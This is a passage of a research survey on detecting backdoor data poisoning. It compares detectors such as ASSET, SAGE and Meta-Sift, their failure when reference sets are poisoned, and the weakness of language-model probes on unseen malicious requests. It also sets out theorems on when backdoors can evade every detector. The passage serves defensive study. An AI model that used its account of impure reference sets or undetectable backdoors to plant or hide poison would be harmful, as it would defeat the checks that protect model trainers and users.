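| Confusion training | 250 | 100% | 14.4% | 100% | 19.3% |
| ASSET | 1,000 | 99.5% | 0.55% | 100% | 0% |
| ASSET | 100 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 99.9% | 0.01% |
| ASSET | 10 | 98.2% | 1.04% | 100% | 0.18% |

The table can't rank the two detectors because their rows come from different papers, and Qi and colleagues deliberately used low poison rates. But ASSET lost little when its reference set shrank from 1,000 pictures to one per class. The bound on false alarms would not lead us to expect this, since even the small network has about 1,500 weights. ASSET probably needs so few reference pictures because it also learns from the clean majority in the suspect data. It sets its threshold from the suspect data too, by fitting a normal curve to the half with the lowest losses and flagging examples whose losses are far above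 it. This assumes that no more than half of the data is poisoned.

### When the reference set contains poison

Both detectors assume that every reference example is clean. Pan and colleagues tested what happens to ASSET when this is false, using 5% *BadNets* poison and 1,000 reference pictures. Recall fell from 99.5% to 85.4% with one poisoned picture in the reference set, to 78.7% with five, and to 0.16% with ten. ASSET had learned to give a low loss to pictures with the trigger, as an autoencoder does when it memorises contamination.

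In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found the same weakness in five other defences. Only one of them looks for poisoned examples. MNTD judges whether a whole model has a backdoor, and the other three repair a model or train one despite bad data.

| Defence | Measure | Clean reference set | Impure reference set | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Recall | 99.95% | 3.11% | 1 in 100 |
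| MNTD | AUC | 0.999 | 0.628 | 10 in 1,000 |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success | 18.8% | 62.7% | 30 in 1,000 |
| I-BAU | Attack success | 12.6% | 81.8% | 8 in 1,000 |
| MW-Net | Model accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% | 20 in 100 |

Zeng and colleagues summarise these results as showing that less than 1% of poison is enough to cause a dramatic decline, but their figures show this only for I-BAU. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%. With 20% of its reference labels wrong, MW-Net still kept accuracy above the 70.0% measured without it.

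A larger reference set reduces overfitting but is harder to keep clean. If 1% of the suspect data is poisoned and the defender picks reference examples from it at random, the chance of picking no poisoned examples is 90% for a set of 10, 37% for 100, 8% for 250 and 0.004% for 1,000. A set of 1,000 would contain ten poisoned examples on average, which is the number that disabled ASSET. ASSET's good results with ten clean pictures are therefore more useful than they first appear, because a set that small is likely to be clean.

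Checking the examples by hand may not help much. Zeng and colleagues found that people could spot most false labels but did little better than chance when an attack changed pictures slightly and left the labels unchanged. According to Han and colleagues, the inspectors in that study missed more than 86% of such poison. At that rate, a random set of 1,000 would still contain eight or nine poisoned examples after inspection.

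Zeng and colleagues instead choose the reference set automatically. Their method, Meta-Sift, splits the suspect data so that a model trained on one part makes large errors on the other, since a model trained on clean data should predict altered examples badly. The selected examples were all clean under a wide range of attacks. The method can leave out many clean examples because the defender needs only a small clean subset, but it isn't a good filter for the whole dataset. When Han and colleagues used its ranking to discard 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, they removed at most 105 of 500 poisoned ones on average.

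### A few verified examples of both kinds

Someone who inspects the data carefully may find some poisoned examples as well as clean ones. Han and colleagues' detector, SAGE, uses both. Its standard set for CIFAR-10 has only 22 examples, with two clean pictures from each of the ten classes and two poisoned pictures in total.

Training an ordinary classifier on 22 examples would be nearly hopeless. SAGE computes 256 features per picture, and a linear classifier on 256 features has VC dimension 257. Such a classifier could usually fit all 22 labels even if they were random, so a perfect fit would be no evidence that it had found the right difference.

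SAGE avoids fitting anything to the verified examples. Han and colleagues train a network on CIFAR-100 to place pictures of the same class close together, then freeze it. To judge a suspect picture, they compute the similarity s between its features and those of each verified example, and weight that example by e<sup>τs</sup>. The picture's score is the share of the total weight that falls on poisoned examples, and SAGE removes the picture if the score is at least 0.5.

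The constant τ, also learned on CIFAR-100, determines how much more weight the closest examples get. If τ is 13, one of the values Han and colleagues report, an example whose similarity is 0.2 lower than another's gets only 7% as much weight. The verdict may therefore depend mostly on the few verified examples from the picture's own class.

When Han and colleagues drew the clean examples at random instead of taking two per class, SAGE removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean pictures instead of about 200, and it needed about five verified poisoned examples, rather than two, to reach similar recall. This may be because a random draw can leave a class with poisoned references but no clean ones, in which case a clean picture from that class may resemble the poison more than anything else in the set.

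Han and colleagues tested SAGE against three clean-label attacks without triggers, each at three strengths, with 500 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10. On average, SAGE found between 480 and 500 of the poisoned pictures and removed between 769 and 995 pictures in all. Its false-positive rate was at most about 1%, but between a third and a half of the pictures it removed were clean. After filtering, no attack succeeded in more than 5% of trials.

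It did less well in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet it found about half of the poison, although the attack's success rate over 20 trials still fell from 30% to 10%. For four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, success rates fell from 90–94% to 13–46%.

The 22 examples may also take far more than 22 inspections to collect. If 1% of the data is poisoned and inspectors never make mistakes, finding two poisoned examples takes 200 inspections on average. If inspectors miss 86% of the poison, it takes about 1,400. The two poisoned examples must resemble the rest of the poison, so SAGE suits a defender who has already caught part of an attack. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if an example verified as clean is actually poisoned.

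### Unfamiliar data

A detector can fail even with a clean reference set if the set comes from the wrong source. Pan and colleagues tested ASSET on a poisoned CIFAR-10, using pictures from other datasets as references. Recall was 98.6% with CIFAR-100 and 87.3% with STL-10, another set of everyday pictures. With traffic signs, ASSET flagged every clean picture and none of the poisoned ones, because ordinary animals and vehicles were anomalous compared with the signs.

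Detectors can also raise many false alarms on a new dataset that contains no poison. Qi and colleagues found that a detector based on image frequencies flagged 0.8% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures but 34.4% of clean traffic-sign pictures. Confusion training flagged 2.2% and 3.3% respectively with its full reference set, but 12.5% on CIFAR-10 with 250 reference pictures.

TraceGuard, Li and colleagues' filter for pictures paired with text, removed between 5% and 10% of the examples from unpoisoned collections with a single source. It removed 20% from an unpoisoned collection that mixed several sources, perhaps because pictures and captions relate differently in each source. TraceGuard removes the smallest share it considers even when its features show no clear group of suspicious examples, so a removal isn't evidence of an attack. It can also remove examples and still miss the poison, as it did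 for one attack at all four poisoning rates tested below 5%.

Supervised detectors face a further problem when the attack is unfamiliar. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes, small classifiers that work on a language model's internal features. These probes look for malicious requests to a finished model rather than poisoned training examples, but they too learn from labelled examples of the harm they are meant to detect. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one collection of malicious requests and one of harmless instructions, then tested it on malicious requests from a different collection.

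| Model supplying the features | Accuracy, familiar collections | Recall, unseen collection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 100% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 99.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 99.2% | 12.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 99.6% | 43.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 99.6% | 36.2% |

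Features from a larger model did not reliably help. The probes seem to have learned the phrasing of the requests in each collection. When Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content with harmless content and kept the sentence structure, the probes classified only 8% to 37% of the new requests as harmless.

A naive Bayes classifier that counted short word sequences was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar collections, so surface differences were enough to do well there. Wang and colleagues showed that a good score on familiar data can be misleading, but they did not report this classifier's accuracy on unseen collections, so their results do not show that a simpler detector would have generalised better.

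### Choosing capacity before seeing the attack

A defender cannot measure recall on an unknown attack, but can find out how well each capacity copes with attacks that played no part in choosing it. The following procedure combines the tests in this section:

1. Set aside clean examples that the detector never sees during fitting, and decide what share of them it may flag.
2. Vary the capacity of the representation and of the decision rule separately. Each time, reset the threshold to stay within the false-positive budget.
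3. Tune on imitations of some families of attack and measure recall on other families. Prefer the capacity with the best worst-case recall.
4. Repeat the comparison with a few poisoned examples in the reference set.

Setting a false-positive budget has the firmest support, because the guarantee is statistical and holds whenever the held-out examples resemble the data to be filtered. Qi and colleagues also define the detector's task as finding the most poison within a limit on false positives. But a small held-out set can check only a loose budget. If a detector flags none of 300 clean examples, its false-positive rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Comparing 20 capacities on the same examples requires about 600 of them for the same guarantee.

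When poison is rare, the false-positive rate must be much lower. If 0.1% of the data is poisoned and recall is 90%, precision reaches one half only when the false-positive rate is down to 0.09%. Confirming that rate would take about 3,300 clean examples with none flagged. A defender with a few hundred clean examples can still filter the data, but can't promise that most of what the filter removes is poison.

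Some evidence supports varying capacity in parts of a detector. Pan and colleagues' small second network greatly improved a large detector, and Qi and colleagues' results depended on the choice of network. Han and colleagues compared representations with 64, 128, 256 and 512 features without using any poisoned data. They chose 256 because it classified clean CIFAR-100 pictures most accurately (73.3%, against 70.2% for 64 features and 72.4% for 512). They did not report whether 256 was also best for finding poison.

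Leaving whole families of attack out of a test can change which detector looks best. Pan and colleagues compared confusion training with ASSET on seven attacks, with 1,000 clean pictures for each detector. On six of the attacks, confusion training had the higher average recall, at 97.5% against 96.4%. The seventh was a clean-label attack with 25 poisoned pictures. Confusion training found none of them, while ASSET found 92%. A defender who had tested only the other six attacks and compared only recall would have chosen confusion training.

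The amount of poison should vary too. Confusion training missed all 25,000 poisoned pictures when half the dataset was poisoned. Pan and colleagues attribute this to settings tuned for small amounts of poison.

The tests by Pan and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues are a strong reason to repeat everything with an impure reference set. But both groups varied the purity of the set while keeping the detector's capacity fixed, so their results don't show whether a smaller detector would have done better. Ley and Silva varied size and contamination together, but they were detecting faults in sensor data, not poison.

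The procedure as a whole still needs a direct test. Researchers could use it to choose a detector's capacity, then compare that detector's recall on a new family of attacks with the recall of detectors of all other capacities at the same false-positive rate.

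## The case that capacity alone cannot settle it

Testing a detector on attack families that weren't used to design it measures how well it detects unfamiliar poison, but only poison that somebody has already invented. Theorems can also cover attacks nobody has invented yet. Several support the third view, that capacity alone can't make a detector reliable, but another shows that effective poisoning is always detectable.

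These results seem to conflict partly because they concern different tasks. A detector may have to find the poisoned examples in a dataset, decide whether a dataset or model contains any poison, or recognise inputs to the finished model that contain the trigger. The theorems also differ in what they assume the detector knows and in whose capacity they measure.

### Backdoors that could be natural features

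The simplest argument concerns a detector of poisoned examples that has access only to the suspect data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. Networks trained on these pictures tended to classify pictures of other things as cats when a hat was added. The hat worked as a trigger, but cats in hats also occur in ordinary photographs.

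Suppose that two identical datasets contain photographs of cats in hats. In one, an attacker added the hats, and in the other, the cats' owners put them on before taking the photographs. A detector computes its verdict from the data, so it must give the same verdict on both, and it will either miss the attack in the first or wrongly flag the second. This is as true of a very large network as of a threshold on one number, because the data contain no record of where the hats came from.

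The pasted hats were only roughly realistic, so a detector might have caught them by traces of the editing. Khaddaj and colleagues expect that more careful editing could remove such traces. Some triggers work without any editing of the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer".

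Every detector must therefore assume something about the clean data or the attack. Some assume latent separability. Others assume that the trigger is small, though a trigger such as a hat may not be, or that poisoned examples don't help a model classify clean ones, which can be false of clean-label poison.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define strength by what happens to a network's output when the training data contain one more example with the feature. Let g(k) be the average output for the labelled class, on examples that have the feature, when k of the training examples have it too. The feature's strength at k is

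g(k + 1) − g(k)

They justify this by arguing that a stronger natural feature would itself make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first. They also point out that when a backdoor succeeds, g is low with no poison and high with all the poison, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between.

Their detector looks for the strongest feature without knowing what it is:

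1. Train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the suspect data.
2. For each example, fit a linear model that predicts the networks' output on it from the list of training examples each network had. The weights estimate how much each training example raises that output.
3. Search for groups of examples that strongly raise one another's outputs.
4. Remove the examples that appear in such groups most often.

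If the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin and the linear models are accurate enough, the group with the largest effect is exactly the set of poisoned examples. Finding that group is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so Khaddaj and colleagues used an approximate search, which is not guaranteed to find it.

They tested the filter on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with 1.5% to 10% of the training data poisoned. Without a defence, networks correctly classified 11% to 76% of pictures with the trigger. After filtering and retraining, they classified 83% to 85% correctly, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The filter usually removed 10% of the data, so when 1.5% was poisoned, at least 85% of what it removed was clean.

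A rival method, which assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve performance on clean ones, did slightly better than Khaddaj and colleagues' method on pictures with the trigger in six of the eight tests. It did worse in the other two, which both used clean-label poison. In one of those, its accuracy on pictures with the trigger was 71%, compared with 85% for theirs.

The strongest-feature assumption failed in one test, with 5% poison. A random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned pictures, more than enough to teach the network the trigger. Adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was about zero, and strength separated poisoned from clean pictures with an AUC of only 0.61. When the researchers trained on random 30% samples instead, the AUC rose to 0.99. The output did rise steeply, as they had argued, but at a smaller amount of poison than they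 first tested. A defender who didn't know the amount of poison would have to try several sample sizes.

### No detector works against every attack

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, asked the easier question of whether a dataset contains any poison. They set no limit on the detector's capacity or computing time. They also gave it the suspect data and the exact distribution of clean examples, which is more information than a real defender has. A detector with only a sample of clean examples, or with the trained model instead of its training data, can't do better than this one.

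Overlap between poisoned and clean examples isn't the obstacle here. Pichler and colleagues require the distributions of poisoned and clean examples to be at least 1 − β apart in total variation distance. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example. If β is 0.001, a detector that knew both distributions could tell a poisoned example from a clean one with an error rate of at most 0.05%.

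The proof uses a defender who doesn't know the poisoned distribution. Suppose there are K possible examples, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks a random list of M = βK examples and draws all the poison from it. The list covers at most a fraction β of the possible examples, so the clean and poisoned distributions are as far apart as the theorem requires.

Until the attacker draws the same entry on the list twice, the poisoned examples are simply independent random draws from all K possibilities, exactly like clean ones. Only repeats can give the attack away. As with shared birthdays in a group of people, repeats are unlikely until the number of examples, N, approaches the square root of M. Averaged over all possible lists, the error rate of any detector is therefore at least

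½ e<sup>−N²/(M − N)</sup>

and at least one list must do as well for the attacker as the average.

With a trillion possible examples and β at 0.001, the list has a billion entries. A detector that receives 10,000 examples has an error rate of at least 45%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the number of possible examples is infinite, no detector can guarantee an error rate below 50%.

Pichler and colleagues calculated that, for an error rate of 10% with β at 0.001, a detector would need at least 10<sup>5</sup> examples for a table of heart-disease patients, 10<sup>9</sup> for a table of census records and 10<sup>3697</sup> for CIFAR-10. The figure for CIFAR-10 counts every possible arrangement of pixel values, most of which look like static. A defender who knows that the data are photographs could rule those out, but doing so assumes something about the clean data.

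Detection is possible when there are very few possible examples, because the detector can compare how often each one occurs with how often it should. With ten possible examples and 10% poison, the paper's other bound guarantees an error rate below 10% once there are about 26,500 examples. With 100 possible examples, the same guarantee requires about 3.8 million.

The theorem doesn't require the poison to affect the trained model. In the proof, the poisoned examples are ordinary examples from a shorter list, and training on them would not plant a useful backdoor. Pichler and colleagues give a small example in which poison changes a classifier's decision boundary and still passes a statistical test, but that test examines the data along only one direction.

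They also prove that restricting the possible attacks can restore detection. If the possible pairs of clean and poisoned distributions are limited enough that a detector can learn from clean examples to recognise unfamiliar data, with enough clean examples it does almost as well as one that knows the attacker's distribution.

### Spare capacity in the victim model

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* measures how much of the victim model's capacity is left over after the model has learned the task, and calls this the memorisation capacity. It is the largest number of separate sets of inputs, where clean data never fall, to which the model's class of functions can assign every combination of labels while still labelling clean data correctly. It can't exceed the VC dimension, because one point from each set would give that many points that the class can label in every way.

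Suppose inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the victim can fit any function whose label changes at most ten times along the line. This class has a VC dimension of 11. If the correct labels change twice, eight changes remain. Giving the wrong label to a single point inside an interval takes two changes, one on each side, so the victim can memorise at least four such points. The chance that a clean input falls exactly on one of them is zero, so accuracy on clean data is unaffected.

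Linear classifiers show why VC dimension is a poor guide to vulnerability. One trigger in *BadNets* was a corner pixel that is always dark in clean digits, so a linear classifier can give that pixel any weight without changing its output on them. In general, if the clean data occupy s of d dimensions and the attacker can add any pattern, the memorisation capacity is at least d − s. But if the clean data fill a convex region and the trigger can't move an example outside it, linear classifiers through the origin have zero memorisation capacity, however many dimensions there are.

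The paper proves that a backdoor can succeed if the memorisation capacity for the allowed triggers is at least 1, and can't if it is zero. The proof assumes that the victim fits all its training data perfectly, including the poison. The number of poisoned examples that suffices depends on the victim's VC dimension but not on the amount of clean data. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents were enough regardless of the amount of clean text.

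A second result concerns finding the poisoned examples. The defender knows which triggers are possible, though not which one the attacker used, and wants a robust classifier, meaning one that gives the correct label even when an input contains any of these triggers. A good filter makes this possible, because the defender can discard the poison and train a robust classifier on what remains. A method for learning robust classifiers from poisoned data can also serve as a filter:

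1. Split the suspect data into two random halves.
2. Train a robust classifier on each half.
3. Use each classifier to label the other half.
4. Remove every example whose given label differs from the predicted one.

A mislabelled poisoned example should fail this check, because the classifier ignores the trigger and predicts the true label. The two problems are only nearly equivalent, since the learning method has to tolerate twice the share of poison that the filter will face. The proof covers only mislabelled poison, and clean-label poison could pass the check.

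A defender can't infer from this equivalence how complex the filter should be. A simple threshold would be enough if it removed enough poison and kept nearly all the clean data, but the filter built from robust classifiers needs enough capacity to do the victim's whole task.

### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied the detection of triggered inputs. Their attacker can change the model directly rather than through its training data, and the trigger is one complete input rather than a pattern. They define a game with four steps:

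1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each half the time, and must say which.

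The defender can read the full description of the function and test it on random inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, the best guaranteed chance of winning is

1 − (a constant) × VC × ε

or 50% if that is larger. VC is the VC dimension of the class that contains f and f*, so the capacity here is that of the attacked model. The constant can vary within fixed limits.

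The defender relearns the function. It labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the function it received and uses them to predict the answer for the input being checked. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f* differ, so the prediction should match f. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the received function's answer.

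If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, this method wins at least about 98.5% of the time. If ε is one in 100,000, the guarantee falls to about 85%, and at one in 10,000 it is no better than guessing. For a model with a VC dimension of 10 million, the guarantee would be 85% only if the backdoor affected at most one input in a billion.

No method can do much better, because the attacker can use a distribution limited to points that the class can label in every possible way. Changing one point's label then gives another function in the class that looks just as ordinary as the first. With 1,000 points, this changes the labels of 0.1% of the inputs.

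The random trigger is essential to the theorem. Consider the class of functions that equal 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else, which has VC dimension 1. If the attacker could choose both functions after learning the trigger, the original could equal 1 only at the trigger, and the backdoored function only at some other random input. The defender would see the same kind of function and input either way, and could only guess whether the function had been backdoored.

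### What is possible and what is fast

The relearning method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that a fast algorithm can learn, but not for every class. Their counterexample is the class of Boolean circuits (networks of logic gates) whose size grows no faster than a power of the input length. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can scramble such a circuit so that no fast detector does noticeably better than guessing.

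The backdoor in that proof changes the circuit's output on only one of the 2<sup>n</sup> possible n-bit inputs. The circuits' VC dimension grows much more slowly than 2<sup>n</sup>, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. But an attacker who trains the whole model can sometimes defeat even that defender. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the trainer of certain deep networks can plant a backdoor that no inspection of the weights can reliably reveal, even with unlimited computing power.

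Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, branching on its value, until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. Christiano and colleagues' detector for random inputs flags an input if it reaches an unusually deep leaf.

Suppose, for example, both trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2<sup>−40</sup>, about one in a trillion. Let the trigger reach a leaf at depth a in the original tree and at depth b in the backdoored one. Any input that matches the trigger on every bit checked along either path reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it too. The paths check at most a + b bits, so such inputs make up at least 2<sup>−(a + b)</sup> of all inputs. That share can't exceed ε, so a + b must be at least 40.

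A random input has at most a 2<sup>−20</sup> chance of reaching any given leaf at depth 20 or more. With 1,000 leaves, it reaches a leaf that deep at most 0.1% of the time. The trigger is a random input to the original tree, so a is almost always below 20, and b is then above 20. A detector that flags every input that reaches depth 20 or more therefore makes each kind of error at most 0.1% of the time.

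This detector compares one number, depth, to a threshold, so it has VC dimension 1, and it takes no longer than running the decision tree once. It can be this simple because depth is easy to measure in a decision tree and happens to expose the backdoor, whereas a scrambled circuit has no comparable number.

### A proof that effective poison is detectable

Esfandiari and colleagues prove their more optimistic theorem with what they call the conformal separability test. It judges one input at a time and needs a dataset that the defender knows to be clean, as well as the suspect one. It works as follows:

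1. Train one model on each dataset.
2. For each possible label, compute a p-value under each model. This is the share of reference examples that fit the model no better than the input would with that label. A low p-value means that the label is implausible.
3. For each label, keep the smaller of its two p-values.
4. Flag the input if even the largest of these is no higher than a chosen limit, such as 0.05.

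The test therefore flags an input when no label is plausible under both models. Suppose a stop sign has a sticker on it. The clean-trained model gives "stop" a p-value of 0.60 and "speed limit" 0.02, while the other model gives them 0.03 and 0.70. Each label has a low p-value under one of the models (0.03 for "stop" and 0.02 for "speed limit"), so the test flags the sign.

The method comes from conformal prediction, which turns any model's outputs into sets of plausible labels with a known error rate. As long as the order of the examples carries no information, a limit of 0.05 means each set leaves out the true label at most 5% of the time, whatever the model's capacity. Esfandiari and colleagues calculate that the two sets share no label at most 9.75% of the time if nothing is wrong. Their calculation treats the two sets as independent, which is doubtful because both concern the same input,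 but without that assumption the limit rises only to 10%.

Under the theorem's definition, an attack is effective on an input if the attacker's label is implausible under the clean-trained model and is the only plausible label under the suspect model. The two models' sets of plausible labels then have no label in common, so the test must flag the input. Much of the theorem's strength comes from this definition, because an attack doesn't count as effective if the correct label remains plausible under the suspect model, even if that model usually gives the attacker's label.

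The experiments used 500 poisoned and 500 clean inputs that neither model had trained on. For a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the reported figures imply that the test missed about 1.2% of poisoned inputs and flagged about 1.6% of clean ones. At those rates, if 1% of inputs were poisoned, about 38% of flagged inputs would be poisoned. For a clean-label attack that succeeded only 35% of the time, the test missed 9% of poisoned inputs and flagged 3% of clean ones.

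The suspect datasets in these experiments were copies of the clean ones with poison applied, so a defender with both could have found the altered pictures by comparing files. The intended use is harder because a source that was once clean keeps supplying data, and the defender wants to know whether someone has since tampered with it.

How much clean data this takes is an open question, and the answer depends partly on the model's capacity. The bound on false alarms needs little data, since 19 reference examples can give a p-value of 0.05 with any model. But a model trained on too little clean data may leave many labels plausible, including the attacker's, and the test would then miss the attack. Esfandiari and colleagues cite a study in which nearly 40% of the inputs in some datasets did not have exactly one plausible label. A more complex model may need more clean data to narrow its sets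 of plausible labels, but the theorem gives no formula for how much.

### Why the theorems are compatible

The theorems make different demands on the attack and give the detector different information.

| Result | What the detector looks for | What it knows | Whose capacity appears | What counts as an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khaddaj and colleagues | Poisoned examples | Suspect data | Nobody's | Planting any feature, even a natural-looking one |
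| Pichler and colleagues | Any poison in a dataset | Suspect data, clean distribution | Nobody's | Using a different distribution, harmful or not |
| *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* | Poisoned examples | Suspect data, possible triggers | The victim's | Mislabelling examples that contain a trigger |
| Christiano and colleagues | A triggered input | The model, random inputs | The attacked model's | Changing the answer to a random input and few others |
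| Esfandiari and colleagues | A triggered input, as a sign of poisoned data | Suspect data, clean data | Nobody's | Replacing one confident answer with another |

The two results that seem to conflict most are from Pichler and colleagues, whose detector fails even when it is given the exact clean distribution, and Esfandiari and colleagues, whose detector succeeds with only a clean sample. They differ in the last column. In Pichler and colleagues' proof, every combination of input and label is equally likely. A model could learn nothing from such data, so it would have no confident answer for an attack to replace. The poison that evades every detector in that proof is therefore not effective in Esfandiari and colleagues' sense.

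Christiano and colleagues' relearning method and the conformal test both compare a suspect model's answer with one that the defender has more reason to trust. The conformal test gets this second answer from known clean data, while the relearning method gets it from the suspect model itself. Relying on the suspect model is safe only if the backdoor affects few enough inputs for a model of that capacity. A defender without clean data therefore has to assume that the backdoor is rare, and the greater the model's capacity, the rarer it has to be.

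Clean data also partly resolve the problem of the cats in hats. If the known clean pictures contain no cats in hats and the suspect ones contain many, the two models may give different answers for a dog in a hat, and the test can flag it. If cats in hats were common in both datasets, the models would give the same answer and the test would not flag the dog, even though a hat would still work as a trigger.

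But the clean-trained and suspect-trained models may also disagree because the source has changed without any attack, for instance if more owners have started dressing up their cats. The test would still flag the same dog. The bound on false alarms doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that new clean examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. A defender whose data change over time can't rely on that assumption and needs other evidence, such as records of who supplied each picture, to tell an attack from a harmless change.
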